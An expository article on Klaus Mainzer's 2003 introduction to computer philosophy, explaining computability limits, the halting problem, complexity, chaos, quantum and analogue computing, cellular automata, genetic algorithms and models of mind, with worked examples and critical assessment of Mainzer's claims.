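# Klaus Mainzer's "Computerphilosophie zur Einführung" (2003)

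## What kind of book is it, and what is "computer philosophy"?

Klaus Mainzer's *Computerphilosophie zur Einführung* ("Computer philosophy: an introduction") is a short German introduction to the philosophical questions that computers raise. Junius, a Hamburg publisher, released the 222-page book in October 2003 as number 283 in its series "zur Einführung". A braille edition followed in 2007.

Each volume in the series introduces newcomers to one thinker or one field. Most cover a person, from Aristotle to Slavoj Žižek. A smaller group covers subjects, and the closest of these to Mainzer's book are the volumes on media theory and the philosophy of science. Readers can expect such a book to survey its subject more than fully defend a position, though Mainzer does announce a thesis in his own description of the book.

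Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy and earned his doctorate at Münster with work on mathematical constructivism, the school that accepts a mathematical object only once someone has shown how to construct it. After a professorship at Konstanz, he held the chair of philosophy and philosophy of science at Augsburg from 1988 to 2008 and became founding director of an institute for interdisciplinary computer science there. The book dates from his time at Augsburg. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), his funded research in the 1990s dealt with self-organisation and complex systems. In 2008 he moved to TUM to run its Carl von Linde Academy, which teaches philosophy and ethics to future engineers and scientists.

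Searches found no table of contents, publisher's description or review of the book, and it is unclear how often other authors cite it. This account of Mainzer's arguments therefore relies on his own summary, six undated sentences in English on his TUM page. The detail comes from other texts by him, chiefly the article *Computer Technology and Evolution* (1998) and the essay *Leben in der Wissensgesellschaft* ("Living in the knowledge society"), which first appeared in 2000 and again in 2002. The other texts are good evidence of what Mainzer thought at the time, but weaker evidence that a particular argument is in the book.

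### The field and its name

According to the summary, computer philosophy analyses "the logical and epistemic foundations and the ethical consequences" of computers. The logical part concerns what a machine can work out by following fixed steps. The epistemic part concerns knowledge, such as what a person has learned when a program has simulated a storm that nobody could calculate by hand. The ethical part concerns what people ought to do with computers.

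The summary translates "Computerphilosophie" as "computational philosophy", which is a little misleading because the English phrase more often means doing philosophy with computer models, while Mainzer's subject is the computer itself.

The summary starts from the claim that computers are the key technology of our society. Few people would have disputed that in 2003, but it doesn't explain why computers should have their own branch of philosophy, since electricity was a key technology too and no one founded a philosophy of electricity. Mainzer's idea of philosophy gives a better reason. In a 2008 interview in TUMcampus, the university's magazine, he rejected the view that philosophy is for ceremonial speeches. He described it as work on the foundations and principles of knowledge, which also connects the models that different disciplines use. Computers fit that description unusually well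 because the theory behind them grew out of logic, and by 2003 physicists, biologists and economists were all building models on them.

### Limits of computability

According to the summary, the main thesis is that previously assumed limits of computability "must be removed or relativized", and the book explains why step by step. Understanding what sort of limit this could be requires two basic terms.

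An algorithm is a procedure of fixed steps that someone can carry out mechanically. In column addition, for example, a schoolchild adds the digits on the right, writes down the last figure of the sum, carries the rest, and moves one column to the left. The child can do this correctly without understanding numbers.

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, devised by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. It can work much like a car's mileage counter. To add 1 to a number on the tape, the head starts at the last digit. If it reads a 9, it writes 0 and moves one square left; if it reads any other digit, it raises that digit by one and stops; if it finds an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. It gets from 199 to 200 in three steps. A real counter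 has a limited number of wheels, but the tape has no end, which is why the model is so general. A function is computable, in the standard sense, if some Turing machine gives the right value for every input and then halts.

To "remove" a limit is to show that it doesn't hold, whereas to "relativize" it is to show that it holds only for a certain kind of machine, or only if one insists on an exact answer. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it is unclear from the summary which limits are supposed to be removed and which relativized. The summary is also in some tension with the 1998 article, where Mainzer warned that the traditional belief in the computability of nature and society had run into severe difficulties.

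### New machines, and what they are supposed to explain

Mainzer's boldest claim in the summary is that quantum computers, nano computers, cellular automata and neural nets "lead to a new understanding" of the expansion of the cosmos, the evolution of life and human consciousness. A quantum computer calculates with physical states that can combine 0 and 1. A nano computer has parts measured in millionths of a millimetre. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state step by step, each according to the states of its neighbours.

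This sentence can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, scientists learn about galaxies, cells and brains by using such systems to simulate them. On the strong reading, galaxies, cells and brains are themselves computing. Mainzer's other writings support both readings, so the 2003 book could have taken either. *Was sind komplexe Systeme?* ("What are complex systems?", 2004) distinguishes a "dynamical view" of the world, which works with equations, from a "computational view", which replaces the equations with algorithms and programs. Mainzer treats the computational view as a method, in line with the modest reading, and asks for an analysis of the resources it requires and its practical restrictions. But the summary of his *Symmetry and Complexity* (2005), also on the TUM page, calls the dynamical systems of nature and society "computational systems processing information and entropy",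 which sounds like the strong reading. In 2011 he and the engineer Leon Chua were asking whether there are limits to treating the universe as digital.

What connects cosmos, life and mind for Mainzer is, in any case, the mathematics of nonlinear systems. His example of a linear system is a weight on a spring: a small pull gives a small swing, a large pull a large one. In a nonlinear system effects are not proportional to their causes, so small differences can grow large. Take the fish in a pond. More fish have more young, but they also crowd each other out. A standard growth law for this, which Mainzer traces to the 19th-century mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, is

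$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

where $x_n$ is the stock in generation $n$, as a share of the most the pond could hold, and $r$ is the strength of growth. With weak growth the stock settles at a fixed level. With stronger growth it swings between two levels. With very strong growth it jumps about irregularly, and then the starting point matters enormously. For $r = 4$, a pond that starts at 0.200 stands at 0.40 after eight generations, while one that starts at 0.201 stands at 0.13. Nothing in the formula is random. Mainzer stresses this point: the law determines every future value, yet in practice no one can forecast far ahead, because no one measures the start precisely enough.

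The same kind of mathematics also describes how order arises, which interests Mainzer most. In self-organisation, an overall pattern arises from the interaction of many parts without a central controller. Mainzer's everyday example is an ant colony. Each ant makes many random movements, and none has a plan of the colony's routes. But the ants leave chemical signals and respond to those of others, so a stable network of trails forms between nest and food. If a few strays find a second food source, the old network can become unstable and a new one may replace it. The distribution of the chemical signals describes the state of the whole colony far more briefly than a list of what every ant is doing. Mainzer calls such a quantity an order parameter, a term from physics.

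In the 2004 text, Mainzer distinguishes three forms of self-organisation. Physical and chemical systems, such as a raindrop or an ice crystal, form patterns through exchanges of energy. Living cells also need the building instructions coded in their DNA. Brains depend on learning as well, because genes provide the ability to learn but do not fix what a person learns. This sequence from matter through life to mind parallels the list of topics in the summary of the *Computerphilosophie*, and it is probably the best available guide to how the book connects them.

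The third form brings in neural networks, which are systems of simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. Mainzer compares a well-known design from the early 1980s, by the physicist John Hopfield, to a heated meeting. People start with many different opinions, argue and influence each other, and settle on a majority view as tempers cool. In the network, the units are points on a grid, each either black or white. Training on a picture of the letter A strengthens the connection between any two units in the same state and weakens it between units in different states. If someone later presents a smudged A, each unit adjusts to the combined influence of the others until the clean letter reappears. No single unit stores the letter, and no central program compares the smudged version with a list.

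Ants, meetings and brains may have little in common except the vocabulary used to describe them. Mainzer (2004), in *Self-organization and emergence in complex dynamical systems*, admitted that people often use these concepts in an intuitive and fuzzy manner. The interviewer in TUMcampus asked whether he was overdoing the parallels. He first merely appealed to reputation, saying that the researchers who had met in Heidelberg to discuss them were highly respected in their fields. He then said that one should compare such models boldly and bring out both what they share and where they differ.

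Mainzer argues more convincingly in the 2004 text that the mathematics doesn't determine what its terms stand for, so using the same equations for a magnet and a network doesn't reduce one to the other. He also concedes that people are not molecules, and that social scientists have no equations of motion for individual behaviour and must use statistics. This position is sensible, but it weakens his case somewhat. Researchers can use shared mathematics to decide where to look for similar behaviour, but they still have to check in each field that the similarity is real.

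### The closing question

The summary ends with the question of how, and to what purpose, computing systems "can, should or may develop in an independent technical co-evolution". Technical co-evolution is Mainzer's term for a development of computing systems that runs alongside human evolution and partly independently of it. Engineers can answer the "can" part of the question, but the "should" part is a matter of values. Since "can" already covers possibility, "may" most likely refers to what people should permit.

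Asking what purpose the development should serve would make little sense if it were completely independent, so Mainzer must assume that people keep some influence over it. The summary leaves the question of purpose open, but elsewhere he says he wants such systems to serve people.

### The book among Mainzer's others

Little of this was new to Mainzer's readers in 2003. Mainzer (1995), in *Computer – neue Flügel des Geistes?* ("Computers: new wings of the mind?"), had already covered nearly the whole programme of computer philosophy in 882 pages. That book, first published in 1994, begins with the history of calculating machines, Turing machines and the limits of what programs can decide, then moves on to complex systems, neural networks and the use of computers in mathematics, the sciences and the arts. Its last part covers theories of knowledge, language, science and mind, and ends with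 computer ethics. The 2003 introduction has about a quarter of the pages, so it must leave out a great deal or cover it much faster.

*Thinking in Complexity*, also published in 1994 and in its third edition by 1997, supplied the general theory. It applies nonlinear dynamics to matter, mind and society, and became his most widely translated book.

Two German books then each took up one theme, and TUM has summaries of both. *Gehirn, Computer, Komplexität* ("Brain, computer, complexity", 1997) presents the brain as a model for computers that learn and organise themselves instead of following a fixed program. It also covers artificial life, the attempt to model or build lifelike processes, and discusses whether technical systems could realise feelings, thinking and consciousness in a "postbiological technical evolution". The term technical co-evolution in the 2003 book looks like a later, milder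 version of that phrase, since "co-" implies that humans are still involved. *Computernetze und virtuelle Realität* ("Computer networks and virtual reality", 1999) covers the knowledge society, including virtual worlds in research, business and art, and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence. A small book from 2000 on the physicist Stephen Hawking is a forerunner of the cosmological theme.

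Mainzer published a second book on computing in 2003, the 295-page *KI – Künstliche Intelligenz* ("AI: artificial intelligence"). The two overlap, but the AI book follows the technology. Its chapters cover logic and computer science, information and evolution, brain research, robotics, the internet, computers built into everyday objects, space flight and extraterrestrial intelligence. Its summary includes a forecast that artificial intelligent systems will become a more urgent challenge for mankind than the genetic technology of the day. Mainzer seems to have used *Computerphilosophie* for the underlying questions of what computing is, what its limits are and what it is for. His short reading list for his 2004 text on complex systems includes the AI book but not *Computerphilosophie*.

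The summary of *Computerphilosophie* does not mention networks or virtual reality, though its phrase about ethical consequences may cover them. The 1999 book and the essay on the knowledge society are more reliable sources for Mainzer's views on those subjects.

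## What can computers compute, and which limits can be moved?

In his 1998 article Mainzer traces the belief in universal calculation back to the 17th century and to the philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. Leibniz hoped for an *ars iudicandi*, or art of judging, that would decide any scientific question by calculation, and an *ars inveniendi*, or art of discovery, that would find and list the solutions to any scientific problem. On this view, a calculating machine should also be able to carry out every lawful process in nature.

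Nobody could say whether this was reasonable until "calculation" had been defined, and the Turing machine supplied a definition. Church's thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an algorithm can. No one can prove this, because "algorithm" is an informal notion. The main evidence is that in the 1930s the American logician Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined computability in very different ways and all arrived at the same class of functions.

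If the Church-Turing thesis holds, no algorithm can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. No digital computer can solve it either, since real computers have limited storage, energy and time and a Turing machine, as *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) points out, does not.

### Listing without deciding

Mainzer turns Leibniz's two arts into two properties of sets. A set is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any given thing and in finitely many steps, whether it belongs to the set. A set is enumerable if some algorithm lists its members one after another, possibly for ever. Every decidable set is also enumerable, because an algorithm can test every candidate in turn and list the ones that pass. But some enumerable sets are not decidable. Mainzer calls this one of the first hints that Leibniz's programme has limits, which is an understatement,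 because a single undecidable set rules out an art of judging meant for every question.

The article gives no example. Mainzer's later essay *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI", 2025) uses the best-known one, the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

Running a program and waiting is not a reliable way to find out whether it stops. Take a program that tries ever larger whole numbers, positive and negative, until it finds three whose cubes add up to 42. For decades nobody knew whether it would stop. In 2019 the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with 17-digit numbers, so the program does stop, but it would not have reached that solution within a human lifetime.

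An algorithm can still list all the programs that stop. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, and writes down each program that stops. Every program that stops eventually appears on the list, but a program that has not yet appeared may run for ever or may just need more time.

No cleverer method can close this gap. Suppose someone had a program H that reads the text of any program, together with an input, and always prints a correct "yes" (it stops) or "no" (it doesn't). A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which works as follows:

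1. D reads the text of some program p.
2. D uses H to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H prints "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "no", D stops.

If D stops when it is run on its own text, H must have printed "no". If D runs for ever, H must have printed "yes". H is wrong in both cases, so no program can always answer the question correctly. Some programs answer it correctly in a great many cases, but each of them must give a wrong answer or no answer in at least one case.

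In the 2025 essay, Mainzer uses the undecidability of the halting problem to explain Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The mathematician David Hilbert had still shared Leibniz's belief that every mathematical problem is decidable in principle. Suppose a formal system could prove every mathematical truth and nothing false. A computer could then go through all possible proofs until it found a proof that a given program stops or a proof that it doesn't. That would decide the halting problem, so no such system exists.

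### Solvable, but too slow

Many problems are solvable in principle but take too many steps to solve in practice. Mainzer turns next to complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, measured for instance in decimal digits. Suppose one method needs $n^2$ steps for an input of length $n$ and another needs $2^n$. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, an input of length 60 takes about four millionths of a second with the $n^2$ method and more than 36 years with the $2^n$ method. At length 100, the $2^n$ method needs about 40 trillion years. With this method, a machine a thousand times faster could handle inputs only about ten digits longer in the same time.

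The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether a round trip through 20 given towns can be shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Adding up the length of a proposed route is easy, but there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes. No one has settled whether every problem in NP is also in P.

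Limits of this kind can be removed. In 2002, a year before Mainzer's book came out, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method that provably decides in polynomial time, without relying on chance, whether any given number is prime. They "removed" a limit in the straightforward sense of the word, with a better algorithm on an ordinary computer.

### Does chaos make the world uncomputable?

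Mainzer doubts that the world is calculable mainly because computability is simple only for linear problems, while most problems in the world are nonlinear. He associates the old belief in a calculable world with Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the present exactly and calculates the whole future from it. He contrasts the demon with Verhulst's growth law for the fish pond, $x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$.

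Start with a stock of 0.2. For $r = 2$ the next values are 0.32, 0.435 and 0.492, and the stock settles at 0.5. For $r = 3.2$ it goes to 0.512, 0.800, 0.513 and 0.799, and from then on it alternates between roughly the last two values. For $r = 4$ no pattern appears. Two ponds that start only 0.0001 apart develop like this:

| Generation | Start at 0.2000 | Start at 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
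| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.581 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.371 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.101 |
| 11 | 0.504 | 0.748 | 0.244 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| 13 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 0.743 |

After 13 generations one pond is practically empty and the other three-quarters full. The gap roughly doubles per generation on average, so counting the fish ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four generations. A forecast for a hundred generations would require knowing the starting stock to about thirty decimal places. Pinball is even harder to predict. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

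All of this is computable. Calculating each generation takes two multiplications and a subtraction, and for $r = 4$ a formula even gives any generation directly, $x_n = \sin^2(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0})$. The forecast fails only because the starting value isn't known exactly, whereas the halting problem is undecidable even when the program and its input are fully known.

Mainzer does say that chaos limits long-term prediction "practically", so he is aware of the difference. But he attributes the limit to exponentially growing computing time, which is only half right. If the calculation uses exact fractions, 1/5 becomes 16/25, then 576/625, and after 13 generations the denominator has 5,726 digits. This growth would soon overwhelm any computer. But if three correct decimals are enough, the numbers can be rounded, and the calculation takes little computing time. It only has to start with about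 one extra binary digit of accuracy for each generation, so the limit is how accurately the starting fish population is known.

The line between linear and nonlinear systems is also the wrong place to put the limit of what can be calculated. The pond with $r = 2$ is nonlinear but predictable. *Reliable AI* (Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023), a survey of the limits of digital hardware, reports that the wave equation, which is linear, can under certain conditions have solutions that no Turing machine can compute. It also reports that solving the heat equation, which is linear too, can be as hard as the hardest problems of counting solutions, which are at least as hard as anything in NP. Mainzer is right that the belief in a calculable world has run into problems, but nonlinearity mainly explains why forecasts fail.

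### Quantum computers

The word "relativized" in the thesis of the 2003 book also has a technical meaning, which Mainzer must have known. Turing described an "oracle machine", a Turing machine that can consult an outside source for answers it could not work out itself. Mainzer compares this to researchers who rely on results from neighbouring fields that they cannot check. With an oracle for the halting problem, which nobody knows how to build, a machine could decide which ordinary programs stop. But the proof about H and D then applies to programs that use the oracle, so the limit only moves up a level, and no machine with the same oracle can decide which of those programs stop.

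Quantum computers exist. A quantum bit can combine 0 and 1, which Mainzer (2020) calls a superposition in *Quantencomputer*. Measuring it gives 0 with a certain probability and otherwise 1. He writes that a machine with many such bits can compute any number of bit sequences at once, but a measurement yields only one of them. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers largely cancel out before the measurement, and people know how to do this only for certain problems. The most famous is factoring large numbers, and much encryption depends on this being difficult. Shor's algorithm does it in polynomial time, while all known classical methods take far longer. Grover's algorithm needs on the order of a thousand steps to search a million unsorted entries, and Bacho and colleagues note that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better.

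According to the same survey, a quantum Turing machine computes exactly the same functions as a classical one. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum machine by storing a number for every possible combination of bits. For 50 quantum bits, that means more than a quadrillion numbers, which fits Mainzer's remark that a quantum computer should overtake a supercomputer at about that size. The imitation may be slow, but it gets the same answers, so the halting problem remains undecidable for quantum computers too.

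Quantum computers threaten a stronger claim, the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can imitate any reasonable computer without an enormous loss of speed. "Relativize" is the right word here, because a problem's difficulty may depend on the kind of machine. But Mainzer goes too far when he writes that one can prove quantum mechanics allows polynomial-time solutions to problems that classical machines cannot solve in polynomial time. For factoring, at least, nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

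Quantum hardware was also far behind the theory when Mainzer described it in 2020. Even the slightest disturbance, such as a change in temperature, can destroy a superposition and cause errors. His examples include an experiment that used a seven-qubit molecule to factor the number 15, and a 2019 IBM machine that kept 20 qubits stable for 75 microseconds.

### Analogue computers

Mainzer's bolder argument is about analogue computers, which represent quantities by continuous magnitudes such as voltages. In the 2025 essay, he argues that Turing machines work with whole numbers and fractions, whereas pressure, heat and many other quantities vary continuously. A digital computer can only approximate a real number with infinitely many decimals. He cites the physicist Roger Penrose's objection that a machine that receives two such numbers digit by digit may never determine whether they are equal.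 Mainzer says a machine that took in real numbers whole could decide problems that no digital computer can.

One of Mainzer's two good illustrations comes from neural networks, whose connections have numerical strengths, or weights. With whole-number weights, simple networks can recognise only what the simplest automata recognise. With fractions as weights, networks that feed their output back into themselves can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and with arbitrary real numbers they can compute more.

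The other comes from medical imaging, where a computer has to reconstruct an image of an organ from a scanner's measurements. A standard tool for such tasks is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for division that works for any table of numbers. According to Bacho and colleagues, no Turing machine can compute it in general, but a Blum–Shub–Smale machine can. The latter is an idealised computer, proposed in 1989, that stores and calculates with exact real numbers.

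The simplest case, the pseudoinverse of a single number $a$, shows where the idealised machine's advantage comes from. The pseudoinverse is $1/a$, or 0 if $a = 0$. Suppose a digital computer has read a million decimals of $a$, all of them zero. If $a$ is exactly zero, the answer is 0, but if a 1 turns up later, the answer is enormous. However many zeros the computer reads, it cannot tell which case it is in. The idealised machine can check whether $a$ equals zero in one step.

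A voltmeter cannot do that either, and this is the main objection to Mainzer's argument. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) attributes the apparent extra power to unlimited precision and noise-free constants. A single real number can contain unlimited information. In principle, its binary digits could even encode the solution to the halting problem, with a 1 in the nth place if the nth program stops and a 0 if it doesn't. But someone would first have to set a dial to that number, and a dial accurate to one part in a million can encode the answers for only about twenty programs. According to the same paper, computation that has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances has exactly the power of a Turing machine.

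Analogue machines don't obviously escape the limits on speed either. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes work by Vergis, Steiglitz and Dickinson, who treat precision as a resource that a machine uses up, like time or energy. Temperature changes and the pull of the moon limit how precise any real device can be. They concluded that an analogue machine must use an exponential amount of some resource to solve a problem thought to need exponential time on a digital one. *Bounded Analog Complexity* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Shannon's general-purpose analogue computer, a mathematical model of the mechanical equation-solvers of his day. This model matches Turing machines in what it can compute and how efficiently, provided its work is measured by the distance its variables travel. Clock time would be misleading, because a machine could appear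 to do less work by letting its variables grow towards infinity.

Mainzer also appeals to a contrast between two theorems. Gödel showed in 1931 that some sets definable over the whole numbers are undecidable, and in 1951 Alfred Tarski published a proof that every set definable over the real numbers is decidable. This contrast supports Mainzer less than it seems to, because Tarski's method is an ordinary algorithm that a digital computer can run. It works because the language it covers, with addition, multiplication and "less than", is too weak to pick out the whole numbers from among the reals, and so cannot express the halting problem.

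Real-number models are still useful. *Beyond Bits* (2026) defends them as a way to see which difficulties belong to a problem itself and which come only from rounding. That is a claim about theory, and Mainzer's position is sound as long as he limits it to theory. Bacho and colleagues, who share his hopes for analogue hardware, concede that physical limitations make exact computation a significant challenge.

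### The claim in Mainzer's later books

Mainzer kept returning to the subject, including in *The Digital and the Real World* (2018), which examines how computable our world is. According to TUM, the book introduces new concepts of computing to bridge the gap between digital programming and the analogue world of "real computing". The chapter list published by the Mathematical Association of America includes hierarchies of computability, real analysis and the complexity of computing with real numbers, technical material that would hardly fit in a short introduction.

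A short German book from the same year, *Wie berechenbar ist unsere Welt* ("How computable is our world"), is more practical. In its introduction, Mainzer (2018) warns that algorithms without theoretical foundations remain blind. He wants to use computability theory and proof theory to make machine learning more secure.

*Grenzen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Limits of artificial intelligence", 2022), which Mainzer wrote with the logician Reinhard Kahle, also deals with practical and conceptual limits. The two argue for a "hybrid AI" that combines logical rules with statistical learning. They evidently did not settle where this would lead, since the book closes with an optimistic vision followed by a sceptical view.

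In a 2025 essay on the same theme, Mainzer wrote that ChatGPT could not do the simplest mathematics and could not really write programs. This is no longer true of such systems. His advice to combine machine learning with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, has held up much better. Neither better language models nor their combination with proof assistants can solve the halting problem, because these systems run on digital computers.

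The strongest version of the claim is in the 2025 book *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems*, on hardware modelled on the brain. According to its abstract, analogue computing "theoretically overcomes the limits of digital Turing computability". The description at TUM adds that quantum computing also opens up solutions beyond those limits, which is wrong if it refers to what can be computed and defensible only if it refers to speed. The claim about analogue computing depends on the word "theoretically". In the 2025 essay, Mainzer separates the task of developing a mathematical theory of computing with real numbers from that of building hardware that realises it. He hopes that memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already flowed through them, will provide the hardware. But memristors are noisy, like all physical devices, and he doesn't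 explain how one could hold a real number exactly.

Mainzer's better argument for such hardware, which the book's abstract puts first, is that brains use very little energy. A chip that did the same work as a digital computer with a fraction of the electricity would be well worth building, even if it could compute nothing beyond what a Turing machine can.

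## Can a computer be alive, and can it think?

Mainzer's 1998 article on artificial life explains how cellular automata and neural nets lead to a new understanding of life and consciousness, an explanation missing from his summary of the 2003 book. He developed the article's main claims in later books and articles.

### Automata that copy themselves

The entry *Cellular Automata* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that all cells in a cellular automaton change at the same moment and that no cell directly affects distant ones.

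The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, used such a grid to prove that a machine can reproduce itself. His automaton has about 200,000 cells, each with 29 possible states and four neighbours (above, below, left and right). The rules therefore have to cover $29^5$ situations, or about 20 million. The automaton contains a coded description of itself, which it first follows to build its offspring and then copies into the offspring. Living cells use their DNA in the same two ways.

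Mainzer accepts von Neumann's proof but finds it a poor model of how life began. Von Neumann required the self-reproducing structure to be a universal computer, as powerful as any Turing machine, but the first self-copying molecules were hardly universal computers. Mainzer notes that without this requirement, very simple automata can reproduce themselves.

A single row of cells is enough. Suppose a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The pattern 1101 then develops like this:

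| Step | Row of cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 |

After two steps there are two copies of 1101 side by side. But this rule eventually copies any pattern, so 1101 contributes nothing to its own reproduction. Von Neumann's requirement excludes such trivial cases. Mainzer is right about the chemistry, but anyone who drops the requirement needs another way to distinguish reproduction from mere copying.

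Computer experiments made famous by the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggest that automata with random starting patterns fall into four classes. In class 1, all cells end up in the same state. In class 2, the grid settles into a fixed or regularly repeating pattern. In class 3, it stays irregular, and a tiny change at the start can alter everything later. Class 4 produces complex local structures that travel across the grid. A well-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and an empty cell comes alive if exactly three are. The glider, a figure of five cells, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal.

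Mainzer matches these classes with the behaviour of nonlinear systems. The fish pond resembles class 1 when it settles at one level, class 2 when it swings between two levels, and class 3 when it is chaotic. Class 4 has no counterpart in the pond, but it fits his idea that organisms and brains lie between the order of an ice crystal and the disorder of a gas.

Wolfram's classes are based mostly on how patterns look on a screen. Mainzer and Chua wanted a firmer basis. In their 108-page essay *The Universe as Automaton* (2011), they treat cellular automata as dynamical systems in their own right and look for analytical models that yield precise predictions. In the later chapters they apply this approach to time, matter, life and the brain, and in the last they consider whether the universe is a computer.

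In *Исследуя сложность* ("Exploring complexity"), an article that appeared in Russian translation, Mainzer (2015) writes that nature doesn't calculate as a computer does, and that molecules, cells and muscles don't "count", although people can model what they do on computers. This is the modest reading of his claims about cosmos, life and mind, but he didn't hold to it for long. According to the TUM summary of his book *Information* (2016), information processing underlies the world as a whole.

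### Breeding solutions

Evolution needs variation and selection as well as reproduction. The engineer Ingo Rechenberg was already using evolutionary strategies to improve technical systems in the late 1960s, and the computer scientist John Holland turned selection into a general method, the genetic algorithm:

1. Create a random population of "genotypes", for example strings of 0s and 1s.
2. Calculate the fitness of each string.
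3. Select strings for reproduction, favouring the fitter ones, and alter them to form a new population.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants to pack the most useful things. The five digits of a string stand for a tent (5 kg, value 8), a stove (3 kg, value 4), food (4 kg, value 7), a camera (2 kg, value 3) and a book (1 kg, value 1). A 1 means the item is packed, and a rucksack that is too heavy has a fitness of 0.

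| String | Contents | Weight | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | tent, stove | 8 kg | 12 |
| 00101 | food, book | 5 kg | 8 |
| 01010 | stove, camera | 5 kg | 7 |
| 10110 | tent, food, camera | 11 kg | 0 |

The two fittest strings become parents. Crossover cuts both after the first digit and swaps the rest, which gives 10101 and 01000. The first child, with tent, food and book, weighs exactly 10 kg and has a fitness of 16, the best possible. The second contains only the stove. Mutation changes a random digit in the second child, say the third, which gives 01100, stove and food, with a fitness of 11. If the parents stay in the population, average fitness rises from 6.75 to 11.75 in one round.

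The cut was lucky, because one digit further along it would have produced an overloaded rucksack and an empty one. Holland also used inversion, which reverses the order of a section of a string. With five objects the hiker could try all 32 combinations, but with 60 objects there are more than a quintillion. A genetic algorithm often finds a good solution to such problems, though it may miss the best one.

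Mainzer's most interesting application is the immune system. He writes that it can recognise about $10^{16}$ different foreign molecules, although the genome has only about 100,000 genes. (Later counts put the number of human genes nearer 20,000, which makes the gap even larger.) No organ directs the process. Researchers represent antibodies and foreign molecules as bit strings and let the antibodies evolve until they match new foreign molecules.

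In the rucksack example the hiker decides what counts as fit, but nobody decides this in nature. Mainzer himself points out in the 2015 article that evolution doesn't optimise anything, and that whatever the conditions favour persists. Genetic algorithms are good evidence that variation and selection can produce solutions nobody designed, but a person still sets the goal.

### Is any of it alive?

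Mainzer divides artificial life into software, hardware and wetware. The software models key concepts of life. In one program, GENESYS, bit strings encode the neural networks of simulated animals. In wetware, which is biochemical, researchers set up suitable conditions in a reactor and let molecules evolve there. Mainzer says such life is "artificial" only because people arranged the conditions. By 2015 he was describing synthetic biology as the step from software to wetware, and he mentions the geneticist Craig Venter's hope of building bacteria that produce hydrogen.

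Neither article clearly calls a program alive, and on Mainzer's own account of life neither should. He explains that a cell needs a supply of energy and matter to keep its structure for a relatively long time. A simulated cell has no such need. The computer running it needs electricity, but it would need just as much to simulate a dead cell. A robot that had to find its own energy and repair its own body would come closer to being alive.

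Mainzer is bolder about the origin of life. He claims that life arises necessarily, according to natural laws, wherever the right conditions exist. But he concedes that nobody knows how matter made the transition to structures that DNA can reproduce, so his claim of necessity remains a conviction until someone explains that step.

In *Leben als Maschine?* ("Life as a machine?", 2010), Mainzer takes up the old comparison between organisms and machines and asks whether biologists have laws and equations, as physicists do, with which to calculate, explain and predict what living things do. The summary at TUM mentions systems biology, which studies how all the parts of a cell or organism work together, and synthetic biology, which builds organisms from the resulting circuit diagrams. In 2015 Mainzer stressed how difficult this is. Engineers can reproduce an electronic circuit's behaviour at will,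 but patients react very differently to the same conditions, which makes even the common cold hard to study.

### Two models of the mind

In the classical computer model, the mind is a program-controlled machine, mental structures are data structures made of symbols, and mental processes carry out algorithms. For example, believing that it is raining means having a certain string of symbols in memory, and deciding to take an umbrella means applying a rule to that string.

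This model rests on functionalism, the philosophical theory that defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from injury and leads to groaning and withdrawal. Brüntrup (2004), in *Zur Kritik des Funktionalismus* ("A critique of functionalism"), compares such a state to a state of a Turing machine, which is defined entirely by its place in the machine's table of rules. On this view, brains and computers could have the same mental states, much as different machines can run the same program.

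Mainzer calls it an illusion to think that program rules could capture all mental abilities, and he concludes that intelligence needs a body. Such rules may be enough for a single motor or cognitive function. But small children can tell toys from food by grasping, tasting and looking long before they have words for them, and much of what guides adults is never put into words either.

He prefers to see the brain as a self-organising network. A magnet illustrates the idea. In hot iron the atoms, each a tiny magnet, point in all directions. When the iron cools below a certain temperature, they line up, and a single number, the average alignment, describes the overall state. In the Hopfield network that restores a smudged letter A, the corresponding order parameter is

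$$m = \frac{\text{correct points} - \text{incorrect points}}{\text{all points}}$$

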